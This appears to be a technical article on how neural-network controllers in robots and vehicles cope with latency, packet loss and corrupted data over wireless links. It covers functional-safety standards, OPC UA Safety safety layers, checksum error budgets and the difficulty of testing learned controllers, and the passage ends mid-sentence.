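# Testing AI controllers against communication faults and unreliable data channels

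## Controllers that depend on a data link

Testing an AI controller against communication faults shows how a machine controlled by a trained model behaves when the data the model needs arrives late, damaged or not at all. These machines include warehouse robots, drones and cars that somebody drives from an office. They depend on a data link, a wireless or remote connection that carries sensor data or commands between the parts of a control system. The hard cases also involve a learned controller, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules.

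Any controller, learned or not, works in a loop. A sensor takes a measurement, the controller computes a command from it, an actuator such as a motor or a brake carries out the command, and the sensor measures again. The command is appropriate only if conditions have not changed much since the measurement. On a machine with short cables between its parts, the delay between measurement and action is short and nearly constant. A radio link makes the delay longer and, worse, variable.

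### Where a link can cut into the loop

If the link sits between the sensor and the controller, the controller works from old or missing measurements. If it sits between the controller and the actuator, a command computed from good data takes effect late. Control theorists keep the two delays apart. The control-theory paper *Stabilization Based Networked Predictive Controller Design for Switched Plants* (2012) uses $\tau_1$ for the trip from sensor to controller and $\tau_2$ for the trip from controller to actuator, and assumes that

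$$h > \tau_1 + \tau_2$$

where $h$ is the time between two measurements. A packet that misses its own time step counts as dropped, and so does a packet that arrives out of order. With 20 measurements a second, $h$ is 50 ms, so under this rule a message that takes 60 ms is as good as lost. Other systems are more lenient and act on whatever came last, which avoids gaps at the price of stale data.

The position of the link matters even when the total delay is the same. If the link from a sensor fails, the controller is still on the machine and can brake, but if the link from a remote controller fails, the motors have only their last command. *CALF* (Purves and Liò, 2026) explains that a common convention in networked control is "zero-order hold", in which the actuator keeps executing the previous command when a packet drops out. This is a poor default for a robot whose last command was to go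 forward, unless something on board stops it.

A link can also separate the whole machine from a remote model or a human. The machine sends measurements over the link and receives commands back. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement for vision-language-action (VLA) models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot sends its latest images over Wi-Fi 7 to a server in the factory. The server returns an action chunk, a sequence of 10 to 50 future movements, which the robot completes before starting the next chunk.

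Designers move the model off the robot mostly for speed. In measurements by Adamopoulos and colleagues on four models, a server with a powerful graphics processor answered up to about three times faster than a small processor on the robot, network time included. They also cite earlier work in which on-board computation shortened a robot's operating time by up to about 45%. A designer who wants quick reactions may well choose the link and accept its occasional delays and faults. According to the literature they review, late answers can cause jerky stop-and-go movement, unsafe navigation and halted assembly lines. Action chunks reduce the problem somewhat. One widely used model, π0, issues a chunk every 500 ms and needs at most 100 ms to compute it, which leaves time for a slow reply. But towards the end of a chunk, the robot is executing movements planned from an image half a second old.

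In remote driving, a human controls the vehicle from a distance. Ding and Eskandarian (2026), in *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles*, model steering and pedal commands that reach the vehicle over 4G after a nominal 60 ms, and after up to 500 ms in their harsher tests, while a small neural network on the vehicle corrects for wind and slope. Other vehicles exchange data with equipment along the road. *BMWs and MINIs drive off production lines fully autonomously* (New Mobility News, 2024) describes this arrangement at BMW's Dingolfing plant, where new cars leave the assembly halls without a driver. Purves and Liò note that drones may switch between satellite, radio and an optical tether according to signal quality, and fly on autonomously when no link is reliable. Industrial machines also take commands over networks, and an overview by the International Electrotechnical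 Commission (IEC, 2022) lists the remote operation of process plants among the uses of its main safety standard.

The BMW cars depend almost entirely on their data link. According to BMW Group's *Automated driving in the factory*, lidar sensors along the route locate the cars and detect obstacles, and an external planner controls the cars' movements. A project manager said in a BMW Group press release that the car itself is "more or less blind". The planner need not be a learned controller, but a learned controller in its place would depend on the link in the same way.

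### A warehouse robot on Wi-Fi

The calculations from here on use one robot. It drives through a warehouse at 2 m/s. A neural network on board plans its path from obstacle positions, measured relative to the robot, that a ceiling camera sends over Wi-Fi 20 times a second. If the data is 200 ms old when the robot acts on it, the robot has moved

$$2\ \text{m/s} \times 0.2\ \text{s} = 0.4\ \text{m}$$

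since the camera took the picture. A rack that the network places 1 m ahead is really 0.6 m ahead. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, another 0.3 m has gone, and the person is 0.3 m away.

*ODG-NoMaD* (2026) explains that a ceiling camera covers free space, obstacles and the robot's own position at once, whereas a camera on the robot has a limited field of view and shelves block much of it. Engineers have long used overhead cameras to locate robots, but using them with a learned navigation model is more recent. *Robot Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance from Randomly Positioned External Cameras* (2026) reports that such a model can work without on-board sensors even when the cameras are only approximately calibrated.

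Real installations resemble the example. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) describes factory robots without cameras or lidar. Fifteen ceiling cameras, most of them about 8 m up, locate the robots by a printed marker and detect obstacles, and the robots receive waypoints and simple motion commands over Wi-Fi. For *Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse* (2026), researchers removed the sensors from their robots, watched six aisles with 30 overhead cameras, and drove the robots with velocity commands sent over Wi-Fi from a single server with learned perception models. In both installations the wireless link is between controller and actuator, while in the example it is between sensor and controller. The 0.4 m is the same in either arrangement, but what remains on board when the link fails is different.

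The example robot also drives faster and gets more frequent updates than some research robots. In *InfraVLA* (2026), four ceiling cameras guide a robot through a simulated warehouse at up to 1 m/s. The model makes three decisions a second, so at top speed the robot covers about 0.33 m between decisions, even over a perfect link. The example robot, at 2 m/s and 20 updates a second, covers 0.1 m between updates. Most of its position error therefore comes from delay and loss, and little from the update rate.

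### Latency, loss and the age of data

Latency is the time a message takes to arrive, and jitter is the variation in that time. Loss means that a message never arrives, and burst loss means that several messages in a row are lost. Purves and Liò model normal Wi-Fi with a mean latency of 30 ms, jitter of 10 ms and 2% loss, and degraded Wi-Fi with 80 ms, 40 ms and 10%. These are simulator settings, and the values in a warehouse full of steel racks may be quite different.

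None of these quantities alone gives the robot's position error. Data age does: the time between the measurement of a value and the moment the controller acts on it. Suppose that the example system needs a constant 50 ms from picture to movement, everything included. Just before fresh data takes effect, the old data has aged by those 50 ms plus one interval of 50 ms between pictures, and each lost message adds another interval. With total latency $L$, interval $T$ and $n$ messages lost in a row, the peak data age is

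$$A_{\max} = L + (n+1)\,T$$

| Messages lost in a row | Peak data age | Distance driven at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 ms | 0.2 m |
| 1 | 150 ms | 0.3 m |
| 2 | 200 ms | 0.4 m |
| 10 | 600 ms | 1.2 m |

Two losses in a row are enough to produce the 0.4 m. The formula also implies that an average loss rate is a poor guide to danger. Ten losses scattered over a minute never push the data age above 150 ms, while ten losses in a row make the robot drive 1.2 m using a single picture.

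The 50 ms in this calculation covers far more than the radio link, and published results are easy to misread because some report only the delay that was added. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) added round-trip delays of 0, 400 and 1000 ms to a real robot arm whose model ran partly on a second computer. Even at "0 ms", camera acquisition, preprocessing, transport, scheduling and the model's own computation take time, so a robot that copes with "400 ms" is using data older than that. Two positions that arrive together can also differ in age, because the fifteen factory cameras described above lack hardware synchronisation and take their pictures at slightly different moments.

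The effect of an old image depends on what happens next, so only a closed-loop test, in which the controller's actions change what it observes, can measure it. In *InfraVLA*, for instance, the model drives the robot, and every new image depends on the robot's earlier movements. Replaying a recording with some messages deleted and comparing the outputs can show that a missing message shifts the planned path by 10 cm, but not whether the robot recovers at the next message or has by then turned into an aisle where the next path is worse.

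### Faults, errors and failures

Safety engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday language uses almost interchangeably. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error.

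Suppose a forklift parks in front of the Wi-Fi antenna. The blocked signal is a fault, the 600 ms old obstacle position in the robot's memory is an error, and the collision with the rack is a failure. The chain can break at any point and usually does, often because the next message overwrites the old position before it does any harm. Which term applies also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For whoever maintains the Wi-Fi, the missing messages are already a failure of the network's service, while the robot so far has only an internal error.

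Avižienis and colleagues note that an external fault can normally do damage only if the system already has an internal fault, called a vulnerability. Here the forklift is the external fault, and it can cause a collision because the planner accepts positions of any age. That internal fault may have lain dormant since the software was installed. Tests that disturb the link are largely a way of finding such dormant faults.

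Avižienis and colleagues also separate content failures, where the information is wrong, from timing failures, where it comes too early or too late. A link that delivers nothing has failed silently. Safety standards use finer categories of communication error, such as repeated and misaddressed messages. Causes can be malicious or non-malicious. A noisy input line is a natural fault, whereas a jammer or an intruder who floods the network intends to disrupt the service. The robot may receive nothing in either case, but a tester can't assume that attacks occur at a measurable rate, as noise does, because an attacker can wait until the robot approaches a crossing.

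A safe state is the condition a machine should enter after a fault is detected. The warehouse robot's safe state is standing still, and the robot needs its braking distance to stop, on top of the 0.4 m it has already travelled. Stopping is not safe for every machine. A drone that cuts its motors in the air falls, and a robotaxi that stops in a live traffic lane creates a new hazard.

### Functional safety and the SIL 2 limit

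IEC defines functional safety as the part of a machine's safety that depends on equipment reacting correctly to its inputs. The basic standard, IEC 61508, was first published in 1998. It is organized around safety functions, which are specific actions that each prevent a specific harm, such as "stop before touching a person". A safety integrity level (SIL) is a target for how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously, ranging from SIL 1 (the least strict) to SIL 4. A SIL in this sense applies to the function, so the Wi-Fi and the neural network don't have their own SILs.

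For functions that run continuously, or that the machine needs at least once a year, the levels correspond to rates of dangerous failure per hour. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a teaching text, gives the range for SIL 2 as

$$10^{-7} \le \text{PFH} < 10^{-6}$$

where PFH stands for the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The upper limit is one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of non-stop operation. For a fleet of 100 robots working around the clock, that would still allow roughly one every 14 months.

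Suppose a risk assessment assigns SIL 2 to the warehouse robot's stopping function, which limits it to one dangerous failure in a million hours. The camera sends 72,000 messages an hour, and at the 2% loss that Purves and Liò use for normal Wi-Fi, 1,440 of them are lost every hour. Making an ordinary radio link more reliable will not close that gap, so the system has to make almost every loss harmless. A loss that stops the robot unnecessarily counts as harmless here, even though it is a nuisance to the warehouse.

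A failure rate works best for hardware that wears out at random, so it covers only part of the problem. IEC classes software errors, wrong specifications and electromagnetic interference separately, as systematic failures, and says their importance is the reason SILs exist. Its overview cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents, of which 44% had their primary cause in the specification and another 15% in design and implementation. The sample is small and comes from process plants and machinery, not robots with neural networks, but it helps explain why a SIL sets more than a maximum failure rate. A higher level also brings stricter requirements for hardware architecture, software, working procedures and tools, as Lundteigen explains.

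## How safety engineering protects messages on an untrusted channel

Safety engineers assume that the network can do anything to a message, and they use software at both ends of the network to make lost and damaged messages harmless. They call the network a black channel and the software at each end a safety layer.

*Adaptive Communication Protocols* (Schwarz and Börcsök, 2024) defines a black channel as a "communication channel without available evidence of design or validation according to IEC 61508", following IEC 61784-3, the international standard for safety messages on industrial networks. The alternative is a white channel, in which all relevant hardware and software meets IEC 61508. A white channel in the warehouse would require certifying the access points, the switches and the camera's network driver, and presumably reassessing them after every firmware update. With a black channel,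 an assessor examines only the safety layers, and ordinary traffic can share the network.

Schwarz and Börcsök also mention an objection by Åkerberg and colleagues, who would prefer a "grey channel" that must meet requirements such as a minimum bandwidth or a maximum latency. These requirements have more to do with usefulness than danger, because when a network is too unreliable to use, a correct safety layer keeps the robot safe by keeping it stationary.

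### The path of one message

OPC UA is a common industrial protocol for exchanging data between machines, and OPC UA Safety is a safety layer that runs on top of it. The OPC Foundation, which publishes both, specifies the safety layer for functions up to SIL 4. The receiver asks for every value it needs. If the warehouse used this protocol, one update of the obstacle positions would go as follows:

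1. The robot's safety layer sends a request with a new sequence number. At the same moment it starts a watchdog, a timer that triggers a safe reaction if no valid reply arrives in time.
2. The camera's safety layer copies the number into its reply and adds the obstacle positions, a code for its own identity, and a 32-bit checksum over all of these.
3. The reply crosses the black channel, which includes the camera's ordinary network software, the switch, the access point and the radio. Any of them may store, delay, repeat or damage it.
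4. The robot's safety layer recalculates the checksum from what it received. If the result matches, it compares the identity and the sequence number with the ones it expects.
5. If these match too and the watchdog is still running, the planner gets the new positions and the next request goes out.

The robot requests each position from the camera so that it can detect delayed data using only its own clock. Each request contains a new number, and a reply with that number must have left the camera after the robot sent the request. If the reply arrives before the watchdog expires, it has therefore spent less time on the network than the watchdog allows. If the camera instead sent its data 20 times a second without requests, a queue could slowly build up in the access point. Messages would still arrive every 50 ms, so a robot that checked only the interval between them would not notice if the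 positions were several seconds old. Time stamps would reveal the delay, but they need synchronized clocks.

### Eight errors and four countermeasures

IEC 61784-3 lists eight communication errors. The OPC Foundation's specification matches them to four measures, and the table adds warehouse examples that are not in the specification. "Timeout with receipt" is the watchdog combined with the reply to a particular request.

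| Communication error | Example in the warehouse | Sequence number | Timeout with receipt | Sender identity | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | A rack 1 m away appears at 5 m | | | | X |
| Unintended repetition | The access point sends an old reply again | X | X | | |
| Incorrect sequence | An older reply overtakes a newer one | X | | | |
| Loss | A forklift blocks the signal | X | X | | |
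| Unacceptable delay | A reply waits in a queue | | X | | |
| Insertion | A reply from an unexpected source turns up | X | | | |
| Masquerade | Ordinary data looks like a safety message | X | | X | X |
| Wrong address | The robot receives data from the camera in the next aisle | | | X | |

Each of the four measures is the only protection against at least one error, so a designer can't leave any of them out. IEC 61784-3 also describes time stamps and sending everything twice, but OPC UA Safety uses neither.

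### What the receiver does with a bad message

The receiver discards every faulty message before it reaches the planner. The next step depends on how long ago the previous error occurred. At SIL 2, if the previous wrong checksum, identity or sequence number was more than six minutes ago, the safety layer sends another request. The watchdog keeps running from the original request, so the second attempt has only the remaining time.

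If the last such error was less than six minutes ago, the receiver replaces the real data with fail-safe substitute values. In OPC UA Safety, these are all binary zeros, with a flag that identifies them to the application as substitutes. The receiver returns to real data only after a person has acknowledged the fault. The OPC Foundation expects that person to check the installation, and treats more than one such event a day at SIL 2 as a sign of interference, overload or poor transmission quality.

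Timeouts get no six-minute allowance. When the watchdog expires, the receiver switches to the substitute values at once. But if an automatic restart is safe, the engineer can configure the receiver to return to real data as soon as communication works again. If every message lost on Wi-Fi caused the watchdog to expire, the robot would stop 1,440 times an hour. The protocol therefore lets the ordinary network software repeat an identical request any number of times, and the engineer sets the watchdog long enough for a few attempts, which slows the reaction to a real fault.

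### How often a checksum misses an error

The receiver always detects a lost or late message if the timer works, but it detects a damaged message only with a certain probability. The usual checksum is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sender treats the message as a binary number, divides it by a fixed divisor using a special arithmetic, and appends the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and misses damage only if the flipped bits form a pattern that still passes the check.

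Let a message have $n$ bits including the checksum, and let each bit flip independently with probability $p$. The probability that the message arrives damaged and still passes the check is

$$P_{\text{re}}(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

where $A_i$ is the number of patterns of $i$ flipped bits that the checksum misses. The factor $p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$ is the probability of one such pattern. Good checksums have $A_i = 0$ for small $i$, which means that they catch every pattern with only a few flipped bits. In the tables of Schwarz and Börcsök, one 16-bit checksum catches up to five flipped bits in 135 bits of data, while a 6-bit checksum catches only two in 57.

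With $v$ messages an hour, the rate of undetected errors is

$$\lambda = v \cdot P_{\text{re}}(p)$$

Schwarz and Börcsök use a factor of 360,000 in their version instead of the expected 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour. The extra factor of 100 seems to convert the channel's share of the safety budget into a figure for the whole safety function.

The formula becomes very simple when the damage is so severe that every bit is as likely to be wrong as right. At $p = 1/2$ all patterns are equally likely, and the checksum misses about one in $2^{32}$ of them:

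$$P_{\text{re}}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right) \approx 2^{-32} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{-10}$$

This is a rule of thumb, not a guarantee. The OPC Foundation calculated the probability that its own checksum misses an error, for all relevant message lengths and for values of $p$ up to 1/2, and found an upper limit of $4.0 \times 10^{-10}$. The checksum does not always perform worst at the highest error rate. At some lengths, none of which the protocol supports, it misses errors several orders of magnitude more often. A designer who picks a 32-bit checksum and assumes one miss in four billion may therefore be badly wrong.

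### One per cent of the budget

According to the 61508 Association's *Functional Safety and Communications* (2024), IEC 61508 requires an estimate of this residual error rate, which counts towards the random failures of the safety function. Communication is usually allowed 1% of the total. Schwarz and Börcsök put the limit for the channel at $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures an hour for SIL 2, compared with $10^{-6}$ for the whole function.

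The 1% is a recommendation, and it applies to each connection separately. *Communication PFH* (PS-cE, 2023), an expert's post on the forum of the industrial network PROFINET, explains that IEC 61784-3 divides a safety function into sensor, logic and actuator, with a logical connection between each part and the next. In a function with two such connections, communication may account for 2%. The warehouse robot has one connection that matters, from the camera to the robot, so its communication budget is $10^{-8}$ an hour.

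The camera sends 72,000 messages an hour, which leaves

$$\frac{10^{-8}}{72{,}000} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-13}$$

undetected errors per message. If the checksum misses $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$ of the corrupted messages, the share of messages that may arrive corrupted is at most

$$\frac{1.4 \times 10^{-13}}{2.3 \times 10^{-10}} \approx 6 \times 10^{-4}$$

or about 6 in 10,000. This is some 43 corrupted messages an hour. Wi-Fi has a checksum of its own and drops most damaged messages before they get as far as the safety layer, so 43 would be a lot. The calculation ignores the Wi-Fi checksum, however, because nobody has validated it.

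Someone still has to ensure that the real link stays below this number, and a radio link can get worse from one hour to the next. Schwarz and Börcsök therefore argue that the failure rate of a wireless channel is not a constant. They propose a protocol that measures the channel continuously and switches to shorter messages or stronger checksums when errors increase. OPC UA Safety uses a cruder solution, the six-minute rule. A function that stops at the second error within six minutes can't stay in operation with more than about ten errors an hour, and ten errors an hour at $4.0 \times 10^{-10}$ each give $4.0 \times 10^{-9}$ undetected errors an hour, less than half the budget. The rule works because nearly all corrupted messages are detectable, so limiting the detected ones also limits the few that go undetected. On a link with 43 corrupted messages an hour, the robot would usually stop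 within minutes.

### What the 2024 amendment changed

The formula above assumes that bits flip independently, a model called the binary symmetric channel. IEC 61784-3 recommends this model unless another fits better. Designers could use it with a bit error probability of at most $10^{-2}$, assuming that this was pessimistic enough.

IEC's *Amendment 1* (2024) rejects that theory for most networks. Many real faults hit a whole run of neighbouring bits at once. Interference causes bursts, a buffer overwrites part of a message, or a receiver slips by one bit and misreads everything that follows. The amendment models such damage as a "uniformly distributed segment", a stretch of the message in which all error patterns are equally likely, and combines it with the older model. If $q$ is the probability of such a fault, the residual error probability is at most

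$$(1-q)\max_{0 \le p \le p_{\max}} P_{\text{re}}(p) \;+\; q \max_{0 \le p \le 1/2} P_{\text{re}}(p)$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the old upper limit. The second term matters because $p$ now runs all the way to 1/2.

Suppose a checksum catches every pattern of up to five flipped bits in a 300-bit message. With independent errors at $p = 10^{-3}$, fewer than one message in a million has more than five flipped bits, so the checksum rarely misses an error. But a burst that scrambles half the message exceeds that limit every time, and the checksum might miss it. Designers who use the older model can therefore greatly overestimate a checksum's reliability. The warehouse calculation still holds because it already assumed completely scrambled messages, and so do the OPC Foundation's figures, which cover values of $p$ up to 1/2. The new model is in an informative annex and is not binding, but a designer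 who relies on the old one alone now has to show that the channel produces only independent errors.

Encryption is one source of such runs. The amendment's list of multi-bit errors includes data errors before decryption. With a common type of encryption, one flipped bit on the radio link scrambles a 128-bit block when the receiver decrypts the message.

### Delays over Ethernet, Wi-Fi 6 and private 5G

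The safety layer makes errors visible, but it also adds delay. *Converging Safety and Security* (Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl, 2026) measured this delay in a complete control chain. A small wireless sensor sent its values to a gateway over IO-Link Wireless, a short-range factory radio, and the gateway passed them on to an industrial controller using OPC UA. The study compared gigabit Ethernet, Wi-Fi 6 and a private 5G network for the link between the gateway and the controller. It tested five configurations on each network, from no protection to a safety layer with full encryption, with 10,000 communication cycles per scenario. An oscilloscope recorded the timing. The equipment stood in an ordinary office where other Wi-Fi networks were active.

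The table gives the mean and maximum delay on the second leg in milliseconds, for three of the five configurations.

| Link | No safety layer | Safety layer only | Safety layer and encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet | 1.78 / 6.47 | 4.29 / 8.27 | 4.12 / 9.80 |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 3.23 / 76.76 | 5.47 / 85.85 | 5.45 / 76.81 |
| Private 5G | 15.36 / 29.53 | 27.02 / 52.37 | 30.88 / 59.44 |

The safety layer adds an average delay of 2 to 12 ms. Beuster and colleagues attribute this to the request, which means every value requires two trips instead of one. The delay is largest on 5G because each trip takes longest there. Encryption adds almost no further delay, except on 5G, where it adds about 4 ms.

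The watchdog timeout must be longer than the slowest acceptable exchange, or the robot stops unnecessarily, so the maximum exchange time matters far more than the mean. Across all configurations with a safety layer, the slowest exchange took 89.54 ms on Wi-Fi and 61.39 ms on 5G. Beuster and colleagues conclude that 5G permits a shorter and more reliable watchdog timeout despite its higher average delay.

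For the warehouse robot, the advantage is modest. The OPC Foundation puts the worst-case reaction time of the communication at twice the watchdog time plus one cycle of the receiver. If the watchdog could be 28 ms shorter on 5G, the worst-case reaction would come 56 ms earlier, and a robot at 2 m/s would travel 11 cm less before it began to brake. But in normal operation the robot would work with data up to 25 ms older, and it would travel at most 5 cm in that time.

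The measurements also probably do not establish a maximum. At 20 messages a second, 10,000 cycles cover a little over eight minutes of driving. A delay so long that it occurs only once a day would affect one exchange in 1.7 million, so this experiment would almost certainly have missed it on either network. Beuster and colleagues describe the 5G delays as "bounded", but they show only that the delays stayed below about 61 ms in a short test with a single sensor. They leave heavy traffic and larger numbers of devices to future work. They also thank Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary and Ericsson, both of which sell 5G networks, for their support. It is still plausible that delays vary less on 5G than on Wi-Fi, since the slowest fully encrypted exchange took about 14 times the average on Wi-Fi and only twice the average on 5G.

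### Why a checksum does not stop an attacker

The measures described so far protect against accidents but not against attackers. The divisor for the OPC UA Safety checksum is public, and the specification includes program code for calculating it. An attacker who can alter messages on the network could change the distance to a rack from 1 m to 5 m, calculate the matching checksum and send the message on. If the traffic is unencrypted, the attacker can also copy the sender's identity, which is the same in every message, and read the sequence number in the request. The probability of $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$ applies only to random damage, not to deliberate changes.

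A message authentication code (MAC) closes this gap with a secret key that only the sender and the receiver have. The sender calculates a short tag from the message and the key and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check the tag. Without the key, an attacker can alter the message but has to guess the new tag. For an ideal four-byte tag, the chance of a correct guess is one in $2^{32}$, the same as for the checksum, but it now holds even for deliberate changes. If the tag also covers the sequence number, the attacker can't reuse an old message either. No code can prevent jamming. If someone blocks the radio or sends a stream of bad messages, the safety layer can only make sure that the robot stops.

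OPC UA Safety contains no security requirements. The OPC Foundation requires a separate threat and risk analysis for the finished system and assumes that OPC UA's security functions are adequate. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2024), the current edition of IEC 61784-3, also excludes security from its scope. This separation is changing in Europe, where the draft standard prEN 50742 calls for cryptographic protection of safety messages. The draft sets levels of protection, which Beuster and colleagues translated into specific methods for their tests. At the lowest level with cryptography, they used a four-byte MAC on the sensor's radio link and a longer signature between the gateway and the controller.

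On the sensor link, the calculation took only 0.36 ms, but the additional bytes were a bigger problem. Without a safety layer, one track of IO-Link Wireless, a shared radio channel with fixed time slots, can serve eight devices every 5 ms. The safety header and checksum reduce this to four, and the MAC reduces it to two. The paper's abstract attributes the whole drop from eight to two to cryptography, but the safety layer alone halves the number of devices. The extra bytes wouldn't matter much for the warehouse robot. On the link between gateway and controller, the overhead grew from 128 to 155 bytes per exchange, which is very little for Wi-Fi. The extra bytes would matter in a factory with dozens of small wireless sensors.

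### After the substitute values arrive

With a safety layer and a MAC in place, an engineer can show that the robot's planner receives either a recent, genuine message from the right camera or a clearly marked substitute value, with a known and very small probability of anything else. This argument covers only the transport of messages, so if the camera's software fails to detect a person, the safety layer still delivers the wrong result as a valid message. IEC also warns that building a safety protocol into an ordinary device does not turn it into a safety device.

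The argument also does not show that the planner responds safely to a substitute value. The OPC Foundation places the application outside the scope of its specification and expects the application's developers to follow IEC 61508. This is a big assumption, because whether a zero is safe depends on what the value represents. A zero for the distance to the nearest obstacle means that the robot is about to hit something, so it will presumably brake, but a zero for the number of obstacles in the aisle means that the aisle is free.

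In a conventional controller, the programmer solves this with a line of code that checks the flag and stops the motors, and a reviewer can read that line. The specification also allows the application to replace the zeros with its own constants. A neural network that receives the zeros as ordinary input has no such line of code, and its reaction depends on what it learned in training.

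## Why a learned controller is not a fault-isolated module

The robot's safety layer is a fault-isolated module, which means it detects faults at its boundary and keeps them from spreading unnoticed. Its specification defines which messages are valid and what happens to the rest. Other software on the robot can't interfere with it, and its earlier tests remain valid if somebody rewrites the planner. The neural network that receives the substitute zeros has none of these properties unless its designers add them.

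ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls the separation between modules "freedom from interference". *A question about ISO26262* (Haworth, 2017), a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the definition as the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another to fail, as when the camera software crashes and the planner then steers into a rack. *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, by the safety consultancy exida, distinguishes this from a common-cause failure, where a single event triggers faults in several elements, as when a power cut disables both the camera and the access point.

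Programmers achieve part of this separation by preventing one program from overwriting another's memory or using up its processing time. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508-3, calls the first spatial independence and the second temporal independence. Both protect the robot's other software from the learned controller, but neither protects the controller from bad data, which arrives through its normal input.

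### An answer for every input

A conventional function that expects a distance between 0.1 m and 10 m can reject a value of 500 m. A neural network applies the same arithmetic to whatever numbers it receives, so it returns a path for any input. A programmer can put a range check in front of the network, but this would not catch the substitute zeros. The obstacle positions are coordinates relative to the robot, perhaps from -10 m to 10 m in each direction, so zero is within the valid range.

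It is also unclear how a learned controller should respond to a strange input. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions. It explains that in machine learning the choice of training data replaces a formal specification, so engineers can't trace a particular behaviour to an individual requirement. The warehouse robot's training data may contain thousands of racks 1 m away, but it won't contain an obstacle at the robot's own position, because the robot would have to be inside it. Nobody has decided how the robot should respond to that input.

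This makes testing harder too. If a hand-written function treats all distances from 0.1 m to 10 m the same way, a tester can try the two limits, a value just outside each and one in the middle. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) conclude in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that such tests don't work for learned components. A network that brakes correctly for a rack at 3 m and at 4 m will probably do so at 3.5 m, but no line of code guarantees it.

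### Entangled inputs

In a typical network layer, every unit combines all the inputs:

$$h_j = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i\Big)$$

where $x_i$ are the inputs, and the weights $w_{ji}$ and the offset $b_j$ come from training. The next layer combines all the $h_j$ again. A false zero for a rack on the left can therefore change how the robot reacts to a person on the right.

Suppose the network has inputs for 20 obstacle positions, any of which can be missing. If a conventional planner checks each position separately, 20 tests cover the missing values. The network's output may depend on which combination of positions is missing, and there are $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million. At 20 updates a second, trying them all would take more than 14 hours for a single scene, with the racks and people fixed in place.

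The same problem affects safety measures inside the network. In conventional software, engineers usually design measures against different risks so that they don't interfere with each other, and verify each one separately. According to TR 5469, this approach fails when the measure consists of additional training data, because the new data may weaken the protection against other risks. For instance, examples that teach the robot to brake when positions are missing might also make it brake in narrow aisles where no positions are missing.

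### Bad values in memory

A single set of positions doesn't show whether an obstacle is moving, so designers often give the network the last few sets together (frame stacking) or use a recurrent network, which carries memory from one decision to the next. With either method, a bad value continues to affect the network after the fault that caused it has ended.

Suppose the robot drives at 2 m/s towards a rack 3 m away. The distances in successive updates, 50 ms apart, should be 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8 m. If a zero replaces a missing middle message, the rack seems to approach at 60 m/s and then retreat at 56 m/s. With four stacked frames, the zero is an input to four decisions in a row, so it can affect the robot for 200 ms, or 0.4 m of driving, even though the link recovered after 50 ms.

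A recurrent memory has no such cut-off. In a very simple one, each update keeps 90% of the old content, so after a second, or 20 updates, a bad value still has

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

or 12% of its original effect. Conventional filters have a memory as well, but the engineer chose the 90% and knows how long to wait. A recurrent network acquires its rate of forgetting in training, and the rate may depend on the input. Clearing the memory after a fault is possible, but the network then loses track of everything that moves, and it needs training for such blank starts in the middle of a drive.

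### Why retraining invalidates old tests

In *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, a review of 83 papers, Zhang and Li (2019) point out that a network that learns only during development has fixed weights afterwards and behaves deterministically. A test result for such a network stays valid as long as nobody changes the network.

But developers do change networks, for example when the warehouse introduces a new type of pallet and the planner needs retraining to steer around it. Retraining adjusts weights that all the robot's reactions share, so it can also change the robot's reaction to two missing messages, which the engineers may have tested for weeks. In hand-written software, they could trace which functions the change affects and repeat only the tests for those functions. Morikawa and Matsubara see no way to do this in detail for a learned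 component, and conclude that the whole system needs revalidation after any retraining.

### Zero, held value or flag

A designer can represent a missing obstacle position in roughly three ways: a zero, the last value received, or a separate input that marks the value as missing. None of them works reliably without suitable training.

| Input for a missing position | What it resembles | What training must include | Main weakness |
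|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | An obstacle at the robot's own position | Drives in which zeros appear and the robot must react correctly | The network can't tell a substitute from a real zero |
| Last value held | An obstacle that moves along with the robot | Drives with held values and gaps of realistic length | Old data looks fresh |
| Zero or held value plus a flag | A marked gap | Drives with the flag set, alone and in combination | The reaction to an unfamiliar flag is arbitrary |

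Two correct implementations of "replace with zero" could make a robot behave differently, because the meaning of the zero depends on the software in front of the network. Many networks receive normalized inputs, from which a preprocessing step has subtracted the average. If the average distance to an obstacle is 4 m, a zero inserted after this step represents an obstacle at 4 m, while a zero inserted before it represents one at 0 m.

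Holding the last value avoids sudden jumps, but the positions are relative to the robot, so the error grows as the robot drives. Conventional code can use the wheel sensors to subtract the distance the robot has driven. That works for racks but not for people, who also move.

A flag is the best option in principle because it separates "nothing there" from "nothing received". OPC UA Safety already supplies one, so the designer only has to connect it to the network. But connecting it to a finished network is useless or worse. Let $f$ be 1 if the value is missing and 0 otherwise, and let $v$ be the weight of this input in one unit, whose sum is $z$. Training adjusts $v$ in proportion to

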